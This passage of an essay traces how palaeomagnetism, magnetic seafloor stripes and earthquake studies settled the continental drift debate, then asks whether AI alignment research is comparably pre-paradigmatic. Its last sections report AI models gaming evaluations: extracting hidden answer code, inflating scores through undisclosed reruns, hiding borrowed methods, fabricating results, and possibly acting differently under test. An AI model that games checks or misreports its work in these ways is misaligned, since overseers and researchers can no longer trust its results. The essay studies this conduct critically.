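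Specialists in particular regions also kept working with the idea. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* says that Wegener's early supporters came almost entirely from the Southern Hemisphere, but that claim overlooks several Europeans. The Swiss geologist Émile Argand used drift to explain the mountains of Asia, and van der Gracht thought Alpine geologists were readier to believe in large sideways movements because they had seen evidence of them. Biologists who studied the distribution of plants and animals also used drift, sometimes recklessly. Wegmann complained that some of them moved Greenland around like a ferry, picking up passengers from other continents.

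### Did geologists already have a paradigm?

American geologists had something close to a paradigm when they judged Wegener's theory. James Dwight Dana had taught that continents and oceans were permanent features, and Schuchert wrote that Americans had fought and won the battle for this view long ago. They combined it with an account of how mountains form from thick troughs of sediment and taught both in their textbooks. Rollin Chamberlin complained that Wegener's theory would force geologists to change most of "the present rules of the geological game". Kuhn would expect this complaint from people defending a paradigm, since it presupposes that the field had agreed rules.

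Opinion was less settled in the rest of the world. Schuchert complained that leading Europeans still believed that continents and oceans could change places. Even in the United States, the agreement that continents stay put did not extend to how mountains form. In 1921 Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building" (Oreskes, 2011, *Plate tectonics*). Worldwide, the earth sciences between the wars look more like the multiple-paradigm sciences that Masterman described, except that the rival groups shared far more than the psychologists did. Schuchert and du Toit identified fossils and dated rocks in much the same way, so each could use the other's data.

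Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, sees two ways of thinking that had coexisted for centuries, one expecting a stable Earth and the other a changing one. He argues that evidence alone rarely moves people from one to the other. In a survey he cites, 22 per cent of the geologists questioned said they had accepted drift before 1961, and about 87 per cent by 1977. His categories are so broad that they put a mapmaker of 1596 in the same camp as Holmes, and they do not easily explain why opinion shifted so quickly after centuries of coexistence. The survey suggests that American geologists were less unanimous than their textbooks, although some who reported accepting drift early may have misremembered.

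Wegmann thought the dispute stayed open because most of the evidence that could decide it lay under the sea. If the continents had moved apart, the seafloor between them should be a gap, and if land had sunk there, the missing pieces should still be on the bottom. Nobody could yet look, so both sides relied on theories they could not prove, and he thought this was why they argued so bitterly. He put his hopes in new devices for pulling long sediment cores from the seabed and in the seismic methods oil companies already used on land.

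## Which results brought earth scientists to agreement, and why did they convince?

The decisive evidence lay under the sea, as Wegmann had said, but the first important new evidence came from rocks on land. In the 1950s physicists and geologists began to use the magnetism preserved in old rocks to work out where the continents had been. Their results favoured drift, but many geologists doubted them. Opinion turned quickly only after 1966, when measurements at sea matched predictions that rival theories did not make.

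### Magnetism in old rocks

As lava cools below a threshold called the Curie temperature, its magnetic minerals take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, and they can keep it for hundreds of millions of years. Sediments can also record the field as their grains settle. Palaeomagnetism is the study of these records.

A rock's magnetism points towards where the magnetic pole was when the rock formed, and its dip shows how far away the pole was. A magnetic needle that can tilt freely lies level at the magnetic equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole. If the field is like that of a bar magnet at the Earth's centre, the tangent of the dip is twice the tangent of the latitude. Lava whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees (tangent 1.15) therefore formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees (tangent 0.575), and the pole was 60 degrees away.

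In 1954 Kenneth Creer, a research student at Cambridge, plotted nine such poles from British rocks of different ages. They fell on a path that began in Arizona, crossed the Pacific to the coast of eastern Asia and ran north to the present pole. *Testing Continental Drift* (Creer and Irving, 2013) explains that if the continents had never moved, rocks from all of them should give the same path. Rocks from different continents gave different paths. CCCOnline's *Paleomagnetic Evidence for Plate Tectonics* shows that the paths for Eurasia and North America put the north magnetic pole in two places at the same time. Closing the Atlantic brings the two paths much closer together.

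### Which rocks could researchers trust?

Many rocks do not keep their original magnetism. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, spent a summer in the early 1950s sawing about 300 cubes of ancient rock for his doctorate. When he measured them again in Toronto, the direction of magnetism had changed in most of them. He recalls in *The Zebra Pattern* (2001) that he could shift the direction by as much as 90 degrees by banging a cube on the table. At a meeting in 1953 the Cambridge geophysicist Keith Runcorn said that choosing stable rocks took a "green thumb". Braun-Blanquet's pupils had made a similar claim about recognising character species, and both claims invited the suspicion that the expert was choosing samples that agreed with him.

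The American geophysicist John Graham had published a better test in 1949. If a flat layer of sediment has a magnetism that points north and dips at 40 degrees, and the layer later bends into an arch, the magnetism will dip at 70 degrees where the beds slope 30 degrees down to the north, and at 10 degrees where they slope 30 degrees down to the south. The researcher calculates what the directions would be if the layer were flat again. If they then agree, the magnetism is older than the fold. If they agree only before this correction, the rock acquired its magnetism after it bent. Graham's fold test doesn't show that the magnetism is as old as the rock, but anyone who can measure the slope of a bed can check the result.

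He applied the same reasoning to pebbles. If pebbles from an old layer kept their magnetism as they tumbled in a river, their magnetic directions should be scattered. If the directions all match, the pebbles became magnetized after they settled.

Magnetic directions vary even among good samples, so researchers needed to know how far to trust an average. In 1953 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a method that treats each direction as an arrow one unit long and lays the arrows end to end. Ten arrows that agree perfectly end 10 units from the start. If they end 9.7 units away, the formula puts the true direction within about 9 degrees of the average, with 95 per cent confidence. If they end only 8 units away, the margin grows to about 26 degrees, and a good deal of drift could go undetected. The method measures only scatter. If the present field has remagnetised every sample in a quarry,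 the samples will agree closely and all be wrong, so researchers still needed a fold test even when the margin was small.

Graham also found a way to clean samples. He told Morley that rocks have a "soft" magnetism, which lightning or another accident can add, and a "hard" magnetism that is usually the original. He removed the soft part by putting each sample in an alternating magnetic field and slowly reducing the field to zero. After this, samples from the same formation agreed much better, and Morley thought researchers no longer needed a special knack for the work. In 1951 the geologist Edward Irving showed that a very sensitive magnetometer built for another purpose could measure the magnetism of rocks. He and G. S. Watson published statistical methods for research on rock magnetism in 1956. Irving later set minimum standards of reliability for the results he included in his surveys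 of the world's poles.

Cox and Doell, two Americans who were not convinced of continental drift, published the strictest review, *Review of Paleomagnetism* (1960). They compiled and evaluated every measurement they could find, including unpublished ones from Runcorn, who supported drift. By then palaeomagnetists had proposed that nearly every continent had moved relative to Europe. Cox and Doell concluded that a rapidly changing magnetic field explained the results from the Mesozoic and early Tertiary (roughly 250 to 35 million years ago) more plausibly than large-scale drift.

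The skeptics were wrong about drift. Frankel describes the polar paths of the 1950s as showing that the continents had moved more or less as Wegener proposed. But the skeptics' caution was defensible. Morley remembers that the paths worked for younger rocks but not for older ones, and nobody knew how steady the ancient magnetic field had been. Their alternative explanation, an unsteady field, was weak because it could account for almost any disagreement between continents.

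### Did the field reverse, or did the rocks?

Another awkward result for palaeomagnetists was that many rocks were magnetised in exactly the opposite direction to the others. Runcorn treated these as if they pointed the right way, supposing that the Earth's field had been reversed when they formed. His critics thought that some mixtures of minerals reverse their own magnetisation as they cool. This was a serious objection, because Japanese researchers had found a volcanic rock that did so every time they heated and cooled it. About 25 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, met in California in 1954 to discuss the question but did not settle it.

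Dating the rocks could show whether minerals or the field itself had caused the reversals. If the field had reversed, all rocks of the same age should agree wherever they came from, whereas if minerals were responsible, normal and reversed rocks of every age should be mixed together. In the 1960s Cox, Doell and Brent Dalrymple dated young lavas by the decay of radioactive potassium into argon. The lavas fell into periods of normal and reversed field, with the most recent change about 700,000 years ago. Neil Opdyke and others then found the same sequence in cores of deep-sea mud. The best evidence for drift would depend on this time scale, which Cox and Doell, the two sceptics of 1960, had helped to produce.

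### The striped sea floor

In the 1950s Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff towed a magnetometer back and forth across the north-eastern Pacific. Their 1961 map showed long parallel stripes where the magnetic field was alternately stronger and weaker than expected. The stripes did not match the shape of the sea bed, and Mason and Raff admitted that they could not explain them.

At about the same time, Harry Hess of Princeton and Robert Dietz proposed that the sea floor spreads. Hot rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges, which are undersea mountain chains, and moves away on both sides, carrying the continents with it. Holmes had suggested something similar three decades earlier.

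Fred Vine, a research student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews combined seafloor spreading with reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. They used a detailed survey of part of the Carlsberg Ridge in the Indian Ocean, which the British ship *Owen* had made in 1962. In *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, Vine and Matthews (1963) first calculated the field that a uniformly magnetic ridge would produce, but it bore little resemblance to the measurements. The calculated field came much closer when they divided the crust into blocks about 20 kilometres wide, with alternately normal and reversed magnetism.

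They proposed that rock records the direction of the Earth's field as it cools at the crest of the ridge. New rock then pushes up through the middle, and the older rock moves away on either side. When the field reverses, the rock cooling at the crest records the new direction, so after many reversals the sea floor consists of strips of normal and reversed rock parallel to the ridge. Over most of the oceans, a ship measures a slightly stronger field above a normal strip, because the strip's magnetism adds to the Earth's, and a slightly weaker one above a reversed strip. Since each strip splits in two at the crest, the pattern on one side should mirror the pattern on the other.

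Vine and Matthews thought that strongly and weakly magnetic rock lying side by side could also produce stripes, but they considered this less plausible. Vine later wrote in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* (1966) that there had been very little concrete evidence for their preferred explanation. Many researchers thought the Pacific stripes did not run parallel to any ridge, and Victor Vacquier, a leading expert, maintained that ridge crests had no parallel stripes except the central one.

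Morley, by then at the Geological Survey of Canada, had the same idea. In February 1963 he sent *Nature* a short paper that included an estimate of how fast the sea floor moved. A pair of stripes, one positive and one negative, averaged about 35 kilometres wide. If the field reversed about every half a million years, the pair took a million years to form, so the floor had moved about 3.5 centimetres a year. He warned that the figure was good only to an order of magnitude.

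*Nature* replied two months later that it had no room. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* kept the paper from April until late August, then rejected it. In his 2001 chapter, Morley quotes the referee, who thought the idea "most appropriate over martinis", but in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986), he remembered the phrase as referring to a cocktail party. Vine and Matthews's paper appeared on 7 September.

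Morley blamed referees with a stake in the outcome, but he was guessing, because someone had cut the signature off the referee's note. A simpler explanation is that he was reinterpreting other people's map, while Vine and Matthews had a new survey and calculated profiles. Lindeman's referees had also wanted more data and less theory. Morley's rejection delayed geology very little because Vine and Matthews published the idea days later, but the editors who rejected his paper could not have known they would. Many geologists now call the idea the Vine–Matthews–Morley hypothesis.

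### A rate that had to fit everywhere

Once researchers had dated the reversals, they could work out how long a stripe took to form. The spreading rate is the distance from the ridge crest to the edge of a stripe, divided by the age of the reversal recorded there. If a reversal 3.4 million years old lies 153 kilometres from the crest, the floor has moved 15.3 million centimetres in 3.4 million years, or 4.5 centimetres a year. The other side moves away at the same speed, so the ocean widens by 9 centimetres a year.

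This is a demanding test because only the spreading rate can be adjusted to make the stripes line up. One stripe edge is enough to fix the rate, and all the other edges must then fall in the right places on both sides of the ridge. Pearl, by comparison, adjusted three constants to fit his curve to thirteen censuses. The table shows where some of the dated reversals should appear at two different rates.

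| Age of reversal (million years) | Distance from crest at 4.5 cm a year | Distance from crest at 1 cm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 31.5 km | 7 km |
| 0.9 | 40.5 km | 9 km |
| 1.8 | 81 km | 18 km |
| 2.4 | 108 km | 24 km |
| 3.4 | 153 km | 34 km |

In an early attempt in 1965, Vine and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson compared the stripes near the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off Vancouver Island, with the time scale of the day. The sea floor seemed to have moved slowly and erratically, at an average of 1.5 centimetres a year. But the time scale wrongly placed the latest reversal at a million years ago and lacked a short normal period about 900,000 years ago, now called the Jaramillo event. With both errors corrected, the estimated rate became much steadier and rose to 2.9 centimetres a year. Vine wrote that he and Wilson could have predicted the Jaramillo event if they had had more faith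 in the idea.

The time scale was missing an event, which Doell and Dalrymple found in lavas and Opdyke's group found independently in sediment. Without this outside evidence, blaming the time scale for a bad fit could easily have become an excuse of the kind Clements used for his climax.

### Eltanin-19

In 1965 the American research ship *Eltanin* crossed the Pacific–Antarctic Ridge several times, towing a magnetometer. Walter Pitman, a graduate student at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, worked on the records with James Heirtzler. *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge* (Pitman and Heirtzler, 1966) shows the profile from the ship's nineteenth voyage below its mirror image. The two matched in fine detail to about 500 kilometres from the crest. Even bumps of less than 50 gammas, about a thousandth of the strength of the Earth's field, appeared on both sides.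 Malinverno notes that the symmetry in Vine and Wilson's earlier study had been clear to only about 100 kilometres.

The stripes nearest the crest matched the dated reversals of the last 3.4 million years if the sea floor had spread at 4.5 centimetres a year. Assuming that this rate had been constant, Pitman and Heirtzler used the more distant stripes to extend the history of reversals to 10 million years. They tested this history on the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, where Vine had found a rate of about 1 centimetre a year. They shrank their Pacific model horizontally by a factor of 4.5 and compared it with magnetic measurements from aircraft. The fit was generally good, especially on the eastern side. The two ridges, in different oceans, had the same sequence of stripes, differing mainly in scale, which would be hard to explain unless both had recorded the same events.

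They also doubled the strength of the central block without knowing why it should be stronger, and their model's stripes were too strong near the ends of the profile. These problems affected the heights of the peaks but not their positions, which the argument depended on.

Two weeks later Vine published similar comparisons for ridges in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian oceans, with spreading rates from about 1 to 4.4 centimetres a year. The small departures from a constant rate were the same on two ridges 11,000 kilometres apart, which suggested that the remaining errors were in the time scale. He also examined about 100 crossings of ridges around the world and found the expected central stripe everywhere except in two areas, where he concluded that spreading had stopped. He was right about the Labrador Sea, where seismic surveys had already revealed a buried, extinct ridge, but geologists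 now know that the other ridge, south-east of South Africa, is still spreading very slowly.

### Earthquakes that slipped the other way

The magnetic evidence all depended on reversals, so an independent test was valuable, and Wilson had supplied one. In many places the crest of a mid-ocean ridge stops at a fracture zone and starts again some distance to one side. Wilson (1965), in *A New Class of Faults and their Bearing on Continental Drift*, proposed that new floor was spreading from each piece of ridge and that the pieces had not moved apart. The traditional view was that a fault had torn a straight ridge apart.

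If a fault tore apart a north-south ridge and left its northern piece further east than its southern piece, the northern side of the fault moved east, and earthquakes there should still push it east. On Wilson's theory, the sea floor between the two crests moves west from the northern piece and east from the southern piece, so the northern side should slip west in an earthquake. Beyond the crests, the floor on both sides of the fracture zone moves the same way, so there should be few earthquakes. Wilson called the active section between the crests a transform fault.

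Seismologists can use records from distant stations to work out which way a fault slipped. The first motion is a push at some stations and a pull at others, depending on where they lie in relation to the fault. Such studies had a poor reputation because in many of them 15 to 20 per cent of the readings contradicted the published answer. For *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges* (1967), Lynn Sykes, who also worked at Lamont, read every record himself. The records came from a new network of more than 125 standard stations, which the United States had built largely to help detect nuclear tests, and from about 45 other stations. Readings from four stations repeatedly contradicted those from stations nearby, and the network's data centre confirmed that three of the four had been recording upside down. After he allowed for this, less than 1 per cent of his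 readings were inconsistent.

Of the 17 earthquakes Sykes studied, ten were on fracture zones that crossed a ridge, and all ten slipped the way Wilson had predicted. If each direction had been equally likely, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. The evidence was slightly weaker than this suggests, because two of the earthquakes were on the same fracture zone, and Sykes had to assume the direction of the fault for one small, remote earthquake. Nearly all the earthquakes on fracture zones also occurred between the ridge crests. Two others, on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge but apparently away from any fracture zone, showed the crust stretching at right angles to the ridge, as expected if the seafloor is spreading.

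Sykes knew what Wilson had predicted when he read the records, whereas Peirce and Jastrow had hidden their cards. But other seismologists had already studied seven of the same earthquakes, and for six of them their fault directions agreed with his to within about 15 degrees. He also pointed to earthquakes on land, such as one at Parkfield, California, in 1966, where the movement of the ground agreed with the direction inferred from seismographs. The visible ground movement gave seismologists a known signal for checking their method, which Collins's critics looked for and which Titchener and Wundt never had for feelings.

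### Why opponents changed their minds

Some of the strongest evidence came from Lamont, a laboratory where drift had little support and whose director, Maurice Ewing, doubted it. Heirtzler and Xavier Le Pichon had stressed that the magnetic pattern changed further from the ridges, which the Vine–Matthews hypothesis did not obviously explain. Then Heirtzler, Le Pichon and Baron (1966), in *Magnetic anomalies over the Reykjanes Ridge*, reported a striking symmetry about that ridge's crest. Le Pichon had argued against spreading in his doctoral thesis, but he changed his mind after seeing the *Eltanin* profile. He later published one of the first calculations of plate motions over the whole globe.

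Wegener's critics had accused him of advocacy, but that charge was hard to make against people who had doubted the idea. Their equipment also had other purposes. The magnetometer that Mason and Raff towed was developed from a wartime submarine detector, and the *Eltanin* was making a general survey of Antarctic waters.

The groups knew about one another's work, however. Vine reviewed Pitman and Heirtzler's manuscript, Sykes had seen early copies of both magnetic papers, and all of them knew which result would support spreading. But they had not shared raw data, so a mistake in dating lava could not make a ship's magnetic record symmetrical. Nor could an error in the dates or the ship's record reverse the direction of slip found for an earthquake.

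The palaeomagnetists had been right earlier but had persuaded fewer people. To accept their case, a geologist had to trust judgements about which rocks were stable, how old they were and how Earth's magnetic field behaved, and Cox and Doell had shown that a careful reader could accept the measurements and reject the conclusion. Anyone who held the *Eltanin* profile up to the light could see its mirror symmetry. In the earthquake study, a torn ridge and a transform fault required opposite directions of slip, so supporters of the older view could not adjust it to fit either result.

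None of these results identified the force that moves the continents. Sykes noted that neither the earthquakes nor the stripes gave direct information about what happens at depth beneath the ridges. Wegener's critics had treated the lack of an adequate force as one of the main objections to drift, but earth scientists accepted moving plates while still arguing about what drives them.

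## Is AI alignment in a comparable state?

By the late 1960s, earth scientists on both sides accepted that a symmetrical magnetic record was evidence about whether the sea floor had spread. Alignment researchers do not yet agree on which questions their results should be evidence about, and many call the field pre-paradigmatic.

### One word, several problems

Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), defines the term in a short entry, *Pre-paradigmatic*. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories or methods for addressing them.

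Others doubt even that much agreement. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish three ideals that researchers pursue under the same name.

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure now | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people really use them | An outside standard of what is good for society |
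| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, far more capable systems | Goals that would not lead an AI to seize control |

These ideals can conflict. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make a language model invent fewer facts. This is progress for someone who wants reliable tools or worries about misinformation. Someone who fears a takeover may object that, unless the laboratory also adds specific countermeasures, it has made the system more competent and so more dangerous if its goals turn out to be wrong. Clements and Braun-Blanquet thought each other's plots were useless for classification, but neither thought the other's work was dangerous.

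Researchers don't agree on methods either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists training on human feedback, robustness, interpretability and the evaluation of finished models, and concludes that alignment is better understood as a class of problems than as one.

It is also unclear what a solution would be. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts avoiding a takeover as one goal and asks whether a solution must also let people safely move on to even more capable systems. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares waiting for a solution to expecting a single paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning and that the technical focus on controlling misaligned AI helps developers escape accountability.

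Most of these works are about concepts, by people who think concepts matter, but information theorists got a great deal done while disagreeing about what "information" meant. They had Shannon's channel capacity to work towards, though, and alignment researchers have no comparable number.

### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

The strongest case against calling AI alignment pre-paradigmatic concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that the field has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of simple artificial neural networks.

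Interpretability researchers borrowed neuroscience's methods, along with the ideas that networks represent things and that many neurons can share one representation. To find out what an artificial neuron does, they look for the inputs that excite it most, as Hubel and Wiesel did with neurons in animals in 1959. They disable part of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists cool a patch of brain. Researchers in the two fields also judge success similarly. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

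Sharkey divides the field's history into waves. In the first, from about 2012, researchers showed that networks contained structure people could understand, but they struggled to interpret neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows on a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, reading along its arrow gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can discard. This works as long as the features are rarely active together, but neither neuron represents a single feature.

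The second wave began in 2022, when researchers studied superposition closely and soon adopted sparse dictionary learning. This method represents a network's activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each item is one feature. Sharkey thinks this wave is now in crisis. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. A short list leaves out some features, while a longer list splits others into pieces. Attempts to use the items in practice have had mixed results.

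Plant ecologists had a similar difficulty. Their schools counted very different numbers of associations, and Gleason suspected that there were no natural units to count. Sharkey also suspects that his field chose the wrong unit. He would replace features with mechanisms, which his team tries to find by splitting up a network's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) instead of its activity. He admits that the idea is at an early stage, and he has a stake in it. Adam Shai, commenting on the post, replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument and found that it still seemed to work, so he doubted that the change was fundamental.

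Another commenter, TsviBT, accepted for argument's sake that a paradigm existed and asked what word Sharkey would use instead for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that really matter. Sharkey had already conceded that having a paradigm does not mean anyone has to be happy with it, that neuroscientists had not made huge progress with this one, and that interpretability might well count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. When Shai asked what a typical researcher should do differently depending on whether the field was pre-paradigmatic, Sharkey was not sure it mattered much.

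Most of this disagreement disappears under Kuhn's later view that every school has a paradigm, but only a mature field's paradigm supplies solvable puzzles. Sharkey shows that interpretability has a paradigm in the sense that every school does. TsviBT objects that it is not yet a mature one, and Sharkey's own list of unsolved problems supports this objection. Interpretability is also only one part of alignment. A complete account of how a model works would not settle which of the three ideals the model ought to meet. Alignment therefore looks like Masterman's multiple-paradigm science.

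### Is one paradigm the right thing to want?

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher interested in the philosophy of science, agreed that alignment lacked a paradigm but argued against looking for a single one. He contrasted alignment with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, in which a trained reader can tell where a new result fits without knowing who wrote it. In alignment, he usually had to guess a post's school of thought from the author's name and a few keywords.

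He saw two ways to impose a single paradigm. The first was to build it around a basic idea such as agency and hope that fully understanding that idea would make alignment easy. Such paradigms take decades, sometimes centuries, to mature, and he did not think researchers could count on having that long. The second was to fix the definitions of "AI" and "well-behaved" now and make everyone work within them, which would stop people from asking whether the definitions were right. He preferred to let several paradigms coexist and to sort research by whether it defines the problem, explores a definition or tries to solve the problem as defined.

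Readers objected that they knew of nobody who wanted to impose a paradigm, and Shimi replied that he had met the view only in private conversation. One reader also pointed out that a common scheme for sorting everyone's work is a step towards a paradigm, and Shimi largely agreed. Neither objection undermines his practical advice that researchers state which system and which kind of good behaviour they have in mind. Doing so makes it easier for rivals to use their results, something the vegetation schools only partly achieved at Amsterdam in 1935.

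A more radical objection is that Kuhn is the wrong guide. He wrote mainly about sciences whose members want to understand something and may disagree about what counts as understanding it. Alignment researchers want to build a safe and very capable AI. On this view, they agree on the goal and are confused only about how to reach it, so the Apollo programme is a better precedent than physics.

This is partly right, but Jha and colleagues' three ideals are different goals. A field with engineering goals can also have the kind of shared problem Kuhn had in mind, as communications engineers did after Shannon gave them one. Apollo's engineers could run a rocket motor on a test stand until it broke. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers cannot ethically do the equivalent if the failure they fear would be a catastrophe for civilisation.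 They have to show that the failure will not happen.

Such a claim requires a lot of evidence. If a model does something dangerous once in every thousand uses, a test of a thousand uses will miss the fault more than a third of the time. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 clean results, and the tests must resemble real use. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they have long accident records and know fairly well how aircraft fail. Navaie does not think anyone could yet set a meaningful figure like that for alignment.

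### A subject that researchers can copy

Alignment researchers have one advantage over everyone in the four histories. A researcher with a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can copy the model she is studying, give the copy the same input under the same settings and get practically the same output. She can then change one sentence of the input and see what difference it makes.

AI researchers can repeat experiments in ways that early psychologists could not. Bühler's observers could solve a puzzle afresh only once, but researchers can give a model with fixed weights the same puzzle a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. Researchers who save a copy of a half-trained model can also go back to that stage of training, whereas Angell and Moore could not return a practised reaction-time subject to the state of a beginner.

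Two laboratories can run the same model on the same input a thousand times, get identical results, and still disagree about whether its behaviour counts as "deception". Shai took the limited progress in interpretability as weak evidence that the field lacks the right framework. Neuroscientists could blame slow progress on the difficulty of measuring brains, but interpretability researchers can measure almost anything in a network.

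Copying also helps only people who can get a copy. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined it under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR did get valuable access, including to the model's raw reasoning, but readers cannot tell what the approval process changed, if anything. By contrast, anyone with a quadrat could study vegetation, and Sykes could read the network's records himself, even though it was designed largely to detect nuclear tests.

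### A subject that changes and reacts

The trees that Curtis and McIntosh sampled were much the same a few years later, and Murre and Dros could repeat Ebbinghaus's experiment after more than a century. But AI developers replace their models within months, so a careful study can be out of date before anyone else has tried to repeat it. OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, and by November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) was testing its successors. Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone can keep them.

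New models may also have been trained on earlier studies. When the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could rediscover a recent training method, newer models came out before the write-up was ready, and they showed signs of having memorised the paper describing the method. Ebbinghaus recommended uninformed subjects, but when alignment researchers publish their tests, the next model may be trained on them.

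Some models may behave differently when they are being tested. Navaie notes that an apparent pass may be a sign of deception, which makes the calculation about 3,000 clean results worthless for a model that can recognise a test. Rocks and ponds did not pose this problem, and although Clever Hans came closer, he was not trying to hide anything. Pfungst would have needed much stricter methods if the horse had been trying to deceive him.

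Cheating can spoil a measurement even when the model doesn't hide it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such cases.

The last difference is the time available. More than fifty years passed between Wegener's first lectures and general agreement on plate tectonics, and the delay did little harm. Park could accept Lindeman's paper because he expected its worth to become clear over time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and anyone who fears an AI takeover has reason to want answers before then. People dispute that deadline, and those mainly concerned with social harm from present systems have less reason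 to accept it.

### Papers that models write

Automated research strains quality control in a way that none of the older fields faced. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model further after its basic training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch used a human method as the benchmark, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It had been published too recently for either system to have seen it.

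On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and after adjusting for that the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models inflated their reported scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If a useless method's score varies at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points too high on average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both models also overstated how original their methods were. Among the newer models, GPT-6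 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing this.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a different test. The team took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model is given unfamiliar kinds of data. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored one two and the other one on a scale of one to six, both clear rejections.

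The agents did all the engineering without help and began with ideas that the authors thought reasonable. They then dropped their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Titchener similarly argued against Wundt's theory of feeling from what a single observer failed to notice.

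Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. Their agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Five times a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the agent in charge caught it. The difference may come from the tasks. Epoch's models had to beat a score, which lucky reruns can help them do, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had an open question and instructions to check their subordinates' work.

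Honest papers can still waste a field's time. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections that human experts later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The results resemble Elias's second paper, which solves an easier problem with great skill. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers, a tool that *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting on its own.

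The evidence is thin. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also disclosed that it is known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment, but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement and say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Neither test was mainly about alignment, though the question about personas comes close.

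Better models will not necessarily ease the strain on reviewers, because checking an AI's research can take more human work than producing it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary, reports that its members spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. By contrast, Lindeman spent five years on his lake, and his referees could read the result in an afternoon.

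Kirgis and colleagues explain that ordinary peer review is a weak defence against bad papers. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If reviewers wrongly accept one bad paper in ten, someone who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not disclose the rejections. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged, in its documentation for GPT-5.6, cases of the model "fabricating research results".

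### Which comparisons hold

Plant ecology is the best match for interpretability, because researchers in both fields could collect excellent data and still disagree about the units. But the ecologists' remedy does not transfer well. Whittaker could test their units against altitude, which no school disputed. Interpretability researchers can run a more powerful test by intervening directly in a network, but they have not agreed on what result would show that a feature is real.

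Early psychology is the closest precedent for testing models, since the subject may react to the experimenter and may have learned the expected answer beforehand. Unlike human subjects, models can be copied exactly, so a laboratory that fails to reproduce a result on the same weights can't blame an observer's training, as Titchener could. But developers keep the weights of their best models private, which leaves most researchers in a position closer to that of early psychologists.

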